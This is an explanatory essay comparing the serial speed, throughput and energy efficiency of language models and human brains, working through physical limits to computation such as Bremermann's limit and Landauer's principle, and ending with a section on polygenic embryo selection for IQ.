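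Matrix multiplication is the main operation in a language model. It combines the numbers that represent the text with a large table of weights, which the model learned in training. Small multiplications are inefficient because the chip spends most of its time setting up and waiting for data.

A language model consists of a stack of layers, each of which needs the output of the layer below. One pass through the stack yields one token, a word or part of a word. The next token depends on that one, so the model has to run the whole stack again. The essay assumes 100 layers with two multiplications in each:

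200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

One token therefore takes about 28 million clock cycles. The GPU can work on other people's requests during those 20 milliseconds, but that does not make any one response arrive sooner. The essay concludes that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of its time thought faster than people.

The essay's point about clock cycles is right, but its conclusion goes too far. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 50 tokens per second is about 37 words per second. The essay calls this "not too far from human reading speed", but people read about 4 words per second. The figure of 100 microseconds per multiplication is also a choice, suited to an operator who wants to keep expensive chips busy. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model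 would produce about 1,100 tokens per second, though most of the chip's capacity would go unused.

Memory causes a further delay. The weights of a large model do not fit in a GPU's caches, so the chip has to read them from separate memory for every token. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. At one byte per weight, that is 49 gigabytes. An H100, the A100's successor, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so a single chip would need about 15 milliseconds just to read the weights. Splitting the model across many chips shortens the wait but adds time for them to exchange results.

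### Hardware built for speed

An engineer who works on AI chips replied in the comments under the essay that a fair comparison would give every weight in a model its own multiplier, because a brain has separate hardware for each synapse. A GPU instead shares its circuits among all the weights. For a model with 175 billion weights, the engineer calculated that this change would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 contains. The resulting machine might run about a million times faster than a brain.

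Another commenter objected that the speed of light would prevent this. A chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would be more than a kilometre across, and if signals had to cross it in every cycle, the clock would be limited to about 300 kilohertz. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip with one clock, and that thousands of ordinary-sized chips could each handle part of a layer and pass the results on through optical links. That keeps the clock fast, although the delays between chips still add to the time per token.

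The engineer did not expect anyone to build such a machine. Slower systems that share hardware generate more revenue from the same chips and power. Much of the extra speed would also go unused, because a robot's arms and cameras could not keep up with it and research would soon have to wait for experiments.

Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that their figure concerns what is physically possible, with modern transistors as a lower bound. When they write that AIs could think 10,000 times faster "on current hardware", they can only mean current transistors, because no existing computer comes close to that speed. The 10,000-fold speed-up is a conjecture about a machine that nobody has built. It is reasonable if the 1,000 steps are enough, which depends on how neurons compute.

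Some of the essay's critics claimed more broadly that machines are far faster than people at every task they can do. Chess is a counterexample. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time than people to play at the top level. Machines' speed advantage also varies by task. One commenter estimated it at ten orders of magnitude or more for multiplying 32-bit numbers, but only about a factor of 20 for writing text.

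Machines have since become much faster at writing text. In *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could run its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. The model runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and can keep far more of a model's weights next to the arithmetic units. Cerebras claims in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) that the faster mode does not reduce quality. Both companies are selling the service, and 750 is a maximum, but a gain of that size shows that 50 tokens per second was not a limit on the model itself.

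At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. If the model does the essay's 200 multiplications in sequence, each takes about 6.7 microseconds, which is not far above the minimum for an A100 but still thousands of clock cycles. Smaller models can run faster on similar hardware. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports over 1,000 tokens per second for a reduced coding model.

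### Tokens per second in 2026

Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 100 tokens per second. Each layer depends on the one below and each token on the one before, so the model completes 100 × 100 = 10,000 dependent steps per second. A brain completes about 200, so on this count the model's serial speed is 50 times the brain's.

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists model speeds measured through commercial services. The table uses its figures for 30 October 2026, except for Ultrafast, where the figure is OpenAI's own, and still assumes 100 layers. Speech is set at 150 words per minute (3.3 tokens per second) and reading at 240 words per minute (5.3 tokens per second).

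| Model | Tokens per second | Dependent steps per second | Relative to a brain | Relative to speech | Relative to reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 79 | 7,900 | 40× | 24× | 15× |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 83 | 8,300 | 42× | 25× | 16× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 97 | 9,700 | 49× | 29× | 18× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 75,000 | 375× | 225× | 140× |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 166,300 | 830× | 500× | 310× |

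Unlike the columns for speech and reading, the step counts rely on a guess about the number of layers, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the depth of these models. The counts may also be too high, because some models produce more than one token per pass. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has an optional module for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast component predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Celeris-1 almost certainly uses a similar method or has far fewer layers, since 200 multiplications in sequence would leave only 3 microseconds for each. Artificial Analysis lists no intelligence score for Celeris-1.

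Speeds also vary from week to week. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed K2 Horizon, another fast model, at 1,109 tokens per second on 20 October and at 681 ten days later.

A layer and a neural step are different things, but there is some basis for comparing them, because someone speaking at 3.3 tokens per second has time for about 60 neural steps per token, which is close to the 100 layers assumed for the model. Comparing rates in bits gives a similar result. At four characters per token and one bit per character, 80 tokens per second is about 320 bits per second, some 30 times the human rate that Zheng and Meister found. The leading models of late 2026 therefore produce a sequence of words tens of times faster than a person does, or a few hundred times faster on special hardware.

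Reasoning models use much of their speed to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, most of which the user never sees. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, Artificial Analysis reports that in November 2026 the model took 19.2 minutes per test task at its highest effort setting and 3.1 minutes at its lowest. At the measured 45 tokens per second, the 19.2 minutes comes to about 52,000 tokens, which a person would need more than four hours to say aloud. The rate is lower than October's 79 tokens per second, perhaps because Artificial Analysis now includes the wait before the first token.

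The extra thinking raised the model's score from 43 to 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. The model reached 55 in 8 minutes per task, and the next 11 minutes added only 2 points. A faster machine can therefore use its speed to give better answers, but with diminishing returns. However, comparing the model's output with speech overstates its speed advantage, because a person who sees the answer at a glance does not need the 52,000 tokens.

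### How much arithmetic a brain does

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recommends comparing throughput, the total work done per second, instead of clock rates. Throughput determines how many lines of thought can run at once and how much work can go into each, but not how soon any one finishes.

The most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's throughput is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and considered four methods:

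| Method | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Add up the arithmetic needed to model neurons in enough detail to match what the brain can do | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Functional | Take a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, and scale up | Visual cortex weakly supports the range above; some models of the retina point higher |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power by the least energy an operation can use | At most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
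| Communication | Infer computing capacity from the traffic between neurons | No estimate that he had checked |

The mechanistic range comes from multiplying three uncertain numbers. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and modelling the effect of one spike at one synapse takes perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP. The product ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit at temperature *T* dissipates at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many FLOPs per second. Carlsmith found arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. He gave less weight to the functional method, because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does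 and the retina may not be typical of the brain.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. An estimate based on copying how the brain works can show that a given amount of computation is enough, but a more efficient program might need much less.

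Much of the spread comes from experts' starting assumptions. Some accept a simple model of the neuron until somebody shows that it fails, while others assume by default that all the biological detail matters. More data may not settle this soon. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers. They could observe and change anything in it, but the methods still failed to reveal how the chip processes information.

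An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which matches Carlsmith's central figure. A hundred H100s match the top of his mechanistic range, and reaching 10²¹ FLOP/s would take a million. Nvidia's later B200 is roughly twice as fast. Matching all 8 billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, or 8 billion H100s.

In a single conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about 2 FLOP per token for each of the 49 billion weights it uses. At 78 tokens per second, that is roughly 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, excluding the computation for attending to earlier text. This is slightly below the lowest mechanistic estimate for a brain and less than a hundredth of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The model produces words over 20 times faster than a speaker while probably doing much less arithmetic than the speaker's brain.

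One H100 could do the arithmetic for about 130 such conversations, but it cannot run the model because 1.6 trillion weights do not fit in its 80 gigabytes of memory. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and bandwidth are sufficient, though he notes that they are often the real constraint in AI and brain modelling.

### Traffic and energy

AI Impacts tried to measure the brain's communication directly. In *Brain performance in TEPS*, it used a supercomputer benchmark that counts traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a large random network that a machine can follow each second. In a brain, the neurons are the points of the network, the synapses are the links, and each spike that arrives at a synapse counts as one traversal:

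(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

Sequoia, the record holder in November 2014, reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴, at the low end of the range. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ on the same ranking in 2020.

This estimate has a firmer basis than the FLOP/s figures, because spikes carry nearly all the brain's long-distance traffic and are fairly easy to count, whereas nobody knows what counts as one operation in a neuron. But it assumes that following one link can do the work of one spike, and it leaves out all activity inside the cell. A point in the benchmark network also has only 32 links on average, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. And unlike a brain, which can only use its own wiring, a computer can run any network that fits in its memory.

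How a brain's energy efficiency compares with a computer's depends on how much computation the brain does, which can only be estimated. If a 20-watt brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses 0.02 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. An H100 draws 700 watts for the same throughput, or 0.7 picojoules per operation, 35 times as much. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it is 3,500 times as efficient as the chip, but if it does 10¹³, the chip is about three times as efficient as the brain.

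The traffic estimate gives 0.03 to 1.1 picojoules per signal at a synapse, similar to the energy an H100 uses for one operation. The chip uses much more energy to read from memory. Reading a 16-bit weight from the memory beside the chip takes tens of picojoules, so operators prefer to use each weight for many requests at once. As the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone pointed out to Carlsmith, a brain stores its long-term memories where it computes, so it avoids most of this energy use.

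The difference in power use has little bearing on whether machines can outthink people. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour.

### Advantages that do not depend on speed

Bostrom expected digital minds to have ten advantages, only two of which concern speed. Most of the others would be just as valuable to a machine that thought at human speed, and biological enhancement offers little to match them.

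The clearest advantage machines have over brains is that they can be copied. Each enhanced child needs about twenty years to become a working scientist. A model with 1.6 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, can be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in about two minutes, and the copy starts with everything the original had learned. The number of copies depends only on the hardware available to run them.

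It is also easier to add hardware to a machine than neurons to a brain, because a brain has to fit in a skull and run on what the body can supply, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. With current models, extra hardware mainly allows more copies or longer reasoning, and a more capable model usually requires new training. The difference in storage is larger. People can hold about four or five chunks of information in mind at once, and Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

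The ability to edit software matters most for the pace of improvement. A developer can change a program, test it and restore the old version the same afternoon. Bostrom gives the example of an emulated brain, where researchers could add neurons to one area of the cortex or make the neurons there more excitable, and see what happened. Nobody could run such trials freely on living people, and the full effects of an edited gene might not show until the child had grown up. Designers could also give a machine dedicated modules for programming or engineering, comparable to the specialised circuits that make vision effortless for people.

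Digital minds could share memories as well. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. This requires a common format for memories, which he did not expect the first brain emulations to have. Language models only partly meet this requirement. Copies of one model share weights, but what one copy works out during a task reaches the others only as text or through further training.

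Bostrom also expected a "copy clan" of programs with a common goal to avoid the quarrels and conflicting interests that make human organisations inefficient. But the same uniformity makes it harder for the copies to catch each other's mistakes, since an error that comes from their shared weights is likely to appear in all of them.

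## Bremermann's limit and the physical ceiling on any computer

Bostrom's claim that the ultimate limits of machines far exceed those of a cortex is about physics as well as engineering. Physicists have worked out several limits that apply to any computer, biological or artificial. The best known, Bremermann's limit, depends only on the computer's mass and caps processing at about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram.

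### From mass to bits per second

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, the Berkeley mathematician Bremermann (1962) conjectured that "No data processing system whether artificial or living can process more than" 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass, including the power supply. Processing a bit means sending it through a channel inside the system, such as the link between a computer's memory and its arithmetic unit.

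His derivation has five steps:

1. A machine has to represent information physically, for instance as holes in a card or as voltages. Suppose it uses levels of energy. If it has energy *E* available and can only tell apart levels that differ by Δ*E*, it has *E*/Δ*E* steps of energy to work with.
2. Many small markers hold more information than one large marker. A single marker with seven steps above zero has eight levels, so it holds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Seven markers with one step each hold 7 bits. The most the machine can hold is therefore *E*/Δ*E* bits.
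3. A machine of mass *m* cannot use more energy than *E* = *mc*², where *c* is the speed of light.
4. Bremermann took the energy-time uncertainty relation, Δ*E* Δ*t* ≥ *h*, to mean that a measurement lasting Δ*t* cannot fix an energy more finely than *h*/Δ*t*. Here *h* is Planck's constant.
5. The machine can therefore read at most *mc*²Δ*t*/*h* bits in a time Δ*t*, or *mc*²/*h* bits per second.

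For one kilogram, this gives

*c*²/*h* = (8.99 × 10¹⁶) / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second.

That is 1.36 × 10⁴⁷ per gram. Bremermann's own figure is higher because he rounded up at each stage.

### Problems too big for a computer the size of the Earth

Bremermann then imagined a computer as heavy as the Earth that had been running for as long as the Earth has existed. He allowed it 6 × 10²⁷ grams and up to 10¹⁰ years, and concluded that it could not have processed more than about 10⁹³ bits. He later called problems that need more than this "transcomputational". Modern values for the Earth's mass and age (4.54 billion years, or 1.43 × 10¹⁷ seconds) give a lower total:

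(5.97 × 10²⁴) × (1.36 × 10⁵⁰) × (1.43 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹² bits.

The threshold of 10⁹³ is therefore about nine times too high, but this hardly matters because the problems in question grow exponentially. A circuit with 309 on-off inputs has more than 10⁹³ possible input combinations, too many to test. With the corrected total, a circuit with 306 inputs already has too many.

Many familiar problems lie far beyond the threshold. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, and a mosaic of 100 by 100 black or white tiles has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible patterns. Computers can beat the best chess players, and people can recognise pictures at a glance, because neither has to examine every possibility. The threshold rules out exhaustive search of problems this large, so Bremermann did not expect faster computers alone to solve pattern recognition or theorem proving. This supports Bostrom's preference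 for insight over brute force, but it doesn't show that the insight must come from people.

Quantum computers raise the threshold but do not remove it. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs roughly the square root of the number of steps an ordinary search needs, or about 3 × 10⁴⁶ for the circuit with 309 inputs. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) finds that the minimum energy is also exponentially lower than for an ordinary search. But a circuit with 618 inputs would again need about 10⁹³ steps, even with Grover's algorithm.

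### The theorem that replaced the conjecture

Bremermann knew his argument had gaps. Some of the machine's mass would have to serve as measuring equipment, some readings would be wrong, and he had left out thermal noise. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives Bremermann's rate only when signal and noise are equally strong, and a cleaner signal would carry more information.

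The physics also has faults. Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that the uncertainty relation does not require an accurate energy measurement to be slow. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had already refuted the claim that it does. Critics also objected that several distinct states can have the same energy, so counting energy levels can miss some states. Quantum mechanics does limit how quickly a system can change. The review *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) separates these "quantum speed limits" from uncertainty relations proper, which concern quantities that cannot both have exact values.

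Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved the limit that most later work uses. Two quantum states are distinct, or orthogonal, if a measurement can always tell them apart. A system whose average energy is *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least

*t* = *h* / 4*E*

to change from one state to a distinct one. The proof treats a state as a mixture of components with energies *E*ₙ and weights *p*ₙ that add up to 1. Each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy, so the overlap between the first state and the state at time *t* is

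*S*(*t*) = Σ *p*ₙ exp(−2π*i* *E*ₙ*t* / *h*).

The states are distinct when *S* = 0. Margolus and Levitin applied the inequality cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*), which holds for all *x* ≥ 0, to the real part of *S*. Setting the real and imaginary parts to zero gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, so *t* must be at least *h*/4*E*.

A bit that flips back and forth can therefore change up to 4*E*/*h* times per second. A long sequence of distinct states can run only half as fast, at 2*E*/*h*, or about 3 × 10³³ steps per second per joule.

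Lloyd applied the theorem to an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter occupying one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform 4*c*²/*h* ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among *N* logic gates would not raise the total, because each gate would run at 1/*N* of the speed. High serial speed therefore requires concentrating the energy in a few gates.

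To use all its memory at this speed, Lloyd's laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 590 million kelvin, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong, clearing the errors would release 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

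Estimates based on *mc*² can greatly overstate how much computation living things do. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimated all the information processing that life has ever done by counting chemical bonds made and broken. Their total was eight to ten orders of magnitude below an earlier upper bound, which assumed organisms could compute with their entire mass-energy.

### Loopholes in the energy limit

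The theorem limits how fast a system can pass through distinct states. It also limits computation only if each step of a computation needs a new distinct state.

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, found a quantum design in which energy does not limit the speed of computation. He pictured a calculation as a row of positions, one for each completed operation, with a wave moving along the row. If the wave is as broad as the calculation is long, it passes through only about three distinct states, however many operations there are. The speed per unit of energy then grows with the length of the calculation and has no upper limit. The design saves energy but takes more space, because it uses one extra quantum bit per operation to track progress. Jordan concluded that a true limit on speed must depend on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals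 can travel, as well as on energy.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) describes a task that needs only one quantum bit, or qubit. A machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s and must name a number, either 0 or *n*, that is not the remainder when the count of 1s is divided by 2*n*. An ordinary memory must flip at least one bit for every 1 it reads. The qubit turns by only 1/*n* of a half-turn, which takes 1/*n* of the time of a half-turn at the same field strength. Its states need to be distinct only for the final measurement. The task is very narrow, and small errors in the angle build up over a long string.

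Recent work has made the limits more precise rather than overturning them:

- *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can run at exactly the maximum rate. A system with some chance of being in each of its possible states never can, and this includes anything in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero.
- Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, considered whether relativity could provide extra computing time. A traveller who accelerates hard ages less than a computer left behind, so the answer arrives sooner by the traveller's clock. But acceleration also makes empty space appear hot to the traveller, which limits the gain. For someone who can survive a temperature *T* for a time τ, the speed-up is at most exp(π*kT*τ/*ħ*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant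 and *ħ* is *h*/2π. This rules out infinite speed-ups, but at body temperature it still allows a factor of *e* about 10¹⁴ times over in every second, far beyond anything engineers could use.
- *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation* (2026) proposes an experimental test. If ordinary classical elements underlie quantum mechanics, a large quantum computer would require them to do so much work in so little space that they would have to be much smaller than the Planck scale, about 10⁻³⁵ metres.

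Neurons and conventional chips don't use the quantum loopholes. Other limits stop them long before the energy limit does.

### Heat

The most important of these limits is Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to estimate an upper limit on the brain's throughput. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, but the basic laws of physics never merge two states, so the difference between them must pass into the random motion of the surrounding molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least *k* ln 2, which is why erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) reports that experimenters confirmed the principle for ordinary bits in 2012 and demonstrated a quantum version in 2018.

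At body temperature (310 kelvin), erasing one bit takes at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives 1.6 × 10²² because it uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half the correct value.

The principle applies only to erasure. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation in reversible steps, without erasing anything. Real machines make errors, however, and correcting them requires erasing bits. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the number erased at about ε log₂(1/ε) per step, where ε is the chance that a step fails. If one step in a billion fails, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per step. A reversible machine with that error rate could, in principle, take some 30 million times as many steps per joule as one that erases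 a bit at every step. According to Lloyd, engineers had already built reversible circuits that released considerably less heat than conventional ones, but no commercial processor comes close to a 30-million-fold gain.

Cooling the machine does not reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300, but a perfect refrigerator working between those temperatures uses 99 joules to remove each joule of heat. Cooling also takes power in ordinary data centres. In the model of AI growth in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), a cooling plant that removes four joules of heat per joule of electricity leaves four fifths of the power for computing. The model also includes Bremermann's limit as a cap, but electricity and cooling would stop the growth long before that cap mattered.

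### Distance and memory

Light speed limits serial computation even if energy is unlimited. Bremermann described his conjecture to the computer scientist W. W. Bledsoe in 1960, and Bledsoe used it to calculate the shortest possible time for fetching something from memory. In a single step, a machine can only use information that light can carry to it during that step. A shorter step leaves less matter within reach, and so fewer bits. For a machine of only two bits, made of matter no denser than 20 grams per cubic centimetre, the step cannot be shorter than about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

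The limit is much lower for a machine the size of a brain. Light takes half a nanosecond to travel 15 centimetres, so if each step must wait for a signal to cross the whole machine, it can run at most 2 billion steps in sequence per second. With axons that conduct at 10 metres per second, it can run at most 67, even if the neurons themselves respond instantly.

The Bekenstein bound is the corresponding limit on memory. It sets the most information that a sphere of radius *R* and total energy *E* can hold:

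*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2) bits.

Only a black hole can store as much information as the bound allows. For a 1.4-kilogram brain with a radius of 7 centimetres, the bound is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. The radiation in Lloyd's one-litre laptop would hold only about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit per nucleus would hold about 10²⁵ bits. If each of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses stored ten bits, a generous estimate, the brain would hold 10¹⁶ bits.

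Physics allows both brains and chips ample memory, but accessing it takes time. Lloyd points out that a machine with 10²³ bits would need thousands of years to read them all at 10¹² bits per second, unless it used many channels in parallel.

### Brains and chips measured against the limits

The table compares a 1.4-kilogram, 20-watt brain with the physical limits and with chips scaled to the same power. The chip figures, except the H100's, come from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026).

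| Limit or system | Rate per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Margolus–Levitin limit | 7.6 × 10⁵⁰ operations | 1.4 kg, all available as energy |
| Bremermann's limit | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ bits | 1.4 kg, all available as energy |
| Ordinary matter, Lloyd's estimate | about 10⁴⁰ operations | 1.4 kg, one bit per nucleus |
| Landauer limit | 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures | 20 W at 310 K |
| Human brain, Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP | Arithmetic enough to match the brain |
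| Nvidia R200 chip (2026) | 5 × 10¹⁴ operations | Peak 4-bit arithmetic, scaled to 20 W |
| Nvidia H100 chip | 3 × 10¹³ FLOP | 16-bit arithmetic, scaled to 20 W |
| El Capitan supercomputer | 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP | Sustained 64-bit arithmetic, scaled to 20 W |

The units differ, and a floating-point operation on a conventional chip erases many bits, so only the large gaps in the table are meaningful. Both the brain and the chips fall at least 33 orders of magnitude short of Bremermann's limit, mostly because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their atoms, where they can't use it to compute. Even without that energy, the quantum limit would not constrain the brain. The brain uses 0.1 joules in one 5-millisecond step, enough for 6 × 10³² operations per second by Margolus and Levitin's formula.

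The Landauer limit is much closer, though still far away. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain uses enough energy per operation to erase 7 million bits at the Landauer limit. The R200 uses enough to erase 13 million, so on this measure the brain is about twice as efficient. But the R200's figure is the manufacturer's peak for 4-bit numbers, and assumes that the chip can skip part of the work. The brain's figure could also be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* claims a much larger advantage for the brain, with the cortex outperforming hundreds or thousands of watts of AI hardware at pattern recognition. The R200's peak efficiency does not settle that comparison, because it measures arithmetic, not pattern recognition.

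*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) is an outlier, calculating that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum energy for its computing and communication. It assumes 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, each erasing 128 bits. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same method puts the brain about 8,000 times above the minimum.

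Individual neurons and transistors are also far from the limit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that one spike uses 23 picojoules, enough to erase 7.8 billion bits at the theoretical minimum energy. Reilly and Lloyd give about 10⁻¹⁶ joules for one operation of a modern transistor, some 35,000 times the minimum at room temperature. These figures don't directly compare the efficiency of neurons and transistors, because one spike delivers signals to thousands of synapses, and a chip needs many transistors to do similar work.

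Moving memory closer to the arithmetic units could save more energy than improving the transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, over 30 times the energy of a 16-bit floating-point operation.

### Whether machines have the higher ceiling

Bremermann's limit does not support Bostrom's claim, because a kilogram of neurons and a kilogram of silicon have the same mass-energy and therefore the same limit. If machines have a higher ceiling, it must be because silicon can get closer to the shared limits than neurons can.

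Bostrom is right about serial speed, where the evidence is strongest. Optical fibre carries signals millions of times faster than axons do, transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and no choice of genes could close gaps that large.

The energy advantage is less certain. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. It puts the thermodynamic minimum for a 10-bit arithmetic operation on a conventional digital computer at about 10⁻¹⁸ joules. On those figures, a perfect conventional machine would be only 1,000 times as efficient as a brain, and going far beyond human performance would take a great deal of energy. That estimate of the minimum is probably too high, since erasing 10 to 33 bits at room temperature takes only 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ joules.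 Using this lower range, the machine would be 10,000 to 30,000 times as efficient as a brain. Reversible computing could increase the advantage much further, but only if somebody can build it at scale.

Machines can also be larger and use more power than a brain. A 100-megawatt computer uses 5 million times the power of one brain, so its Landauer limit is 5 million times higher. Five million people have the same combined limit, but they have to communicate through speech and text, while the machine's parts can exchange data at close to the speed of light.

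Bostrom's claim therefore holds for speed and for the size of a single connected system, but for energy efficiency it depends on hardware nobody has built yet. None of the limits measures how well a system uses its operations. Two people with brains of similar mass, power and neuron speed can differ greatly in mathematical ability, so human thinking could improve within these physical limits without faster neurons.

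## Raising intelligence through genes and drugs

Embryo selection is the only genetic method of raising intelligence that anyone can buy. Companies rank couples' embryos by predicted IQ, and one claims an average gain of about 7 points from choosing among ten embryos. Methods that might add 50 points exist only as proposals. The drugs people take to think better have small effects.

### How embryo selection works

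The procedure starts with ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Hormone injections make a woman's ovaries ripen several eggs at once, and a doctor collects them. An embryologist fertilises the eggs and grows the embryos for five or six days, until the survivors have a hundred cells or more. The embryologist then takes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which later forms the placenta, and freezes the embryos while a laboratory reads the DNA. The reading from so few cells is incomplete, so software fills the gaps using the parents' genomes.

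The laboratory then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, a prediction of a trait from the summed small effects of many genetic variants:

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of copies of variant *i* that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and *w*ᵢ is the variant's weight. Geneticists estimate the weights by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They have linked 608 common variants to cognitive ability, up from 385, after enlarging the sample from about 270,000 people to over 430,000. Commercial scores also use millions of variants whose individual effects are too small to confirm.

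Finally, the parents compare the scores and choose an embryo for transfer to the womb. The procedure does not change any embryo's DNA. A couple's embryos differ because each egg and sperm carries a random half of a parent's genes, and the parents can only choose among the resulting combinations.

### What the best of ten is worth

The expected gain is the product of three numbers:

gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × σ.

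The first, *i*(*n*), is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal curve, in standard deviations. The second, *r*, is the score's accuracy, measured by its correlation with ability among siblings. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of ability among siblings. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, half the variance lies within families, so σ is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points.

Nucleus Genomics, a start-up with backing from Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, released a new set of scores called Vitruvian in September 2026. It says that its intelligence score accounts for about 19% of the variance between siblings, which makes *r* equal to √0.19, or 0.44. For ten embryos and for five, the formula gives

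1.54 × √0.19 × 10.6 ≈ 7.1 IQ points,

1.16 × √0.19 × 10.6 ≈ 5.4 IQ points.

Both results agree with the company's whitepaper, which claims a gain of about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five, according to Freedom Bunker. The launch announcement promised 14 points. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) explains that 14 points is the expected gap between the highest and lowest predictions in a batch of ten. Couples who don't select get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the expected gain from selecting is half that gap.

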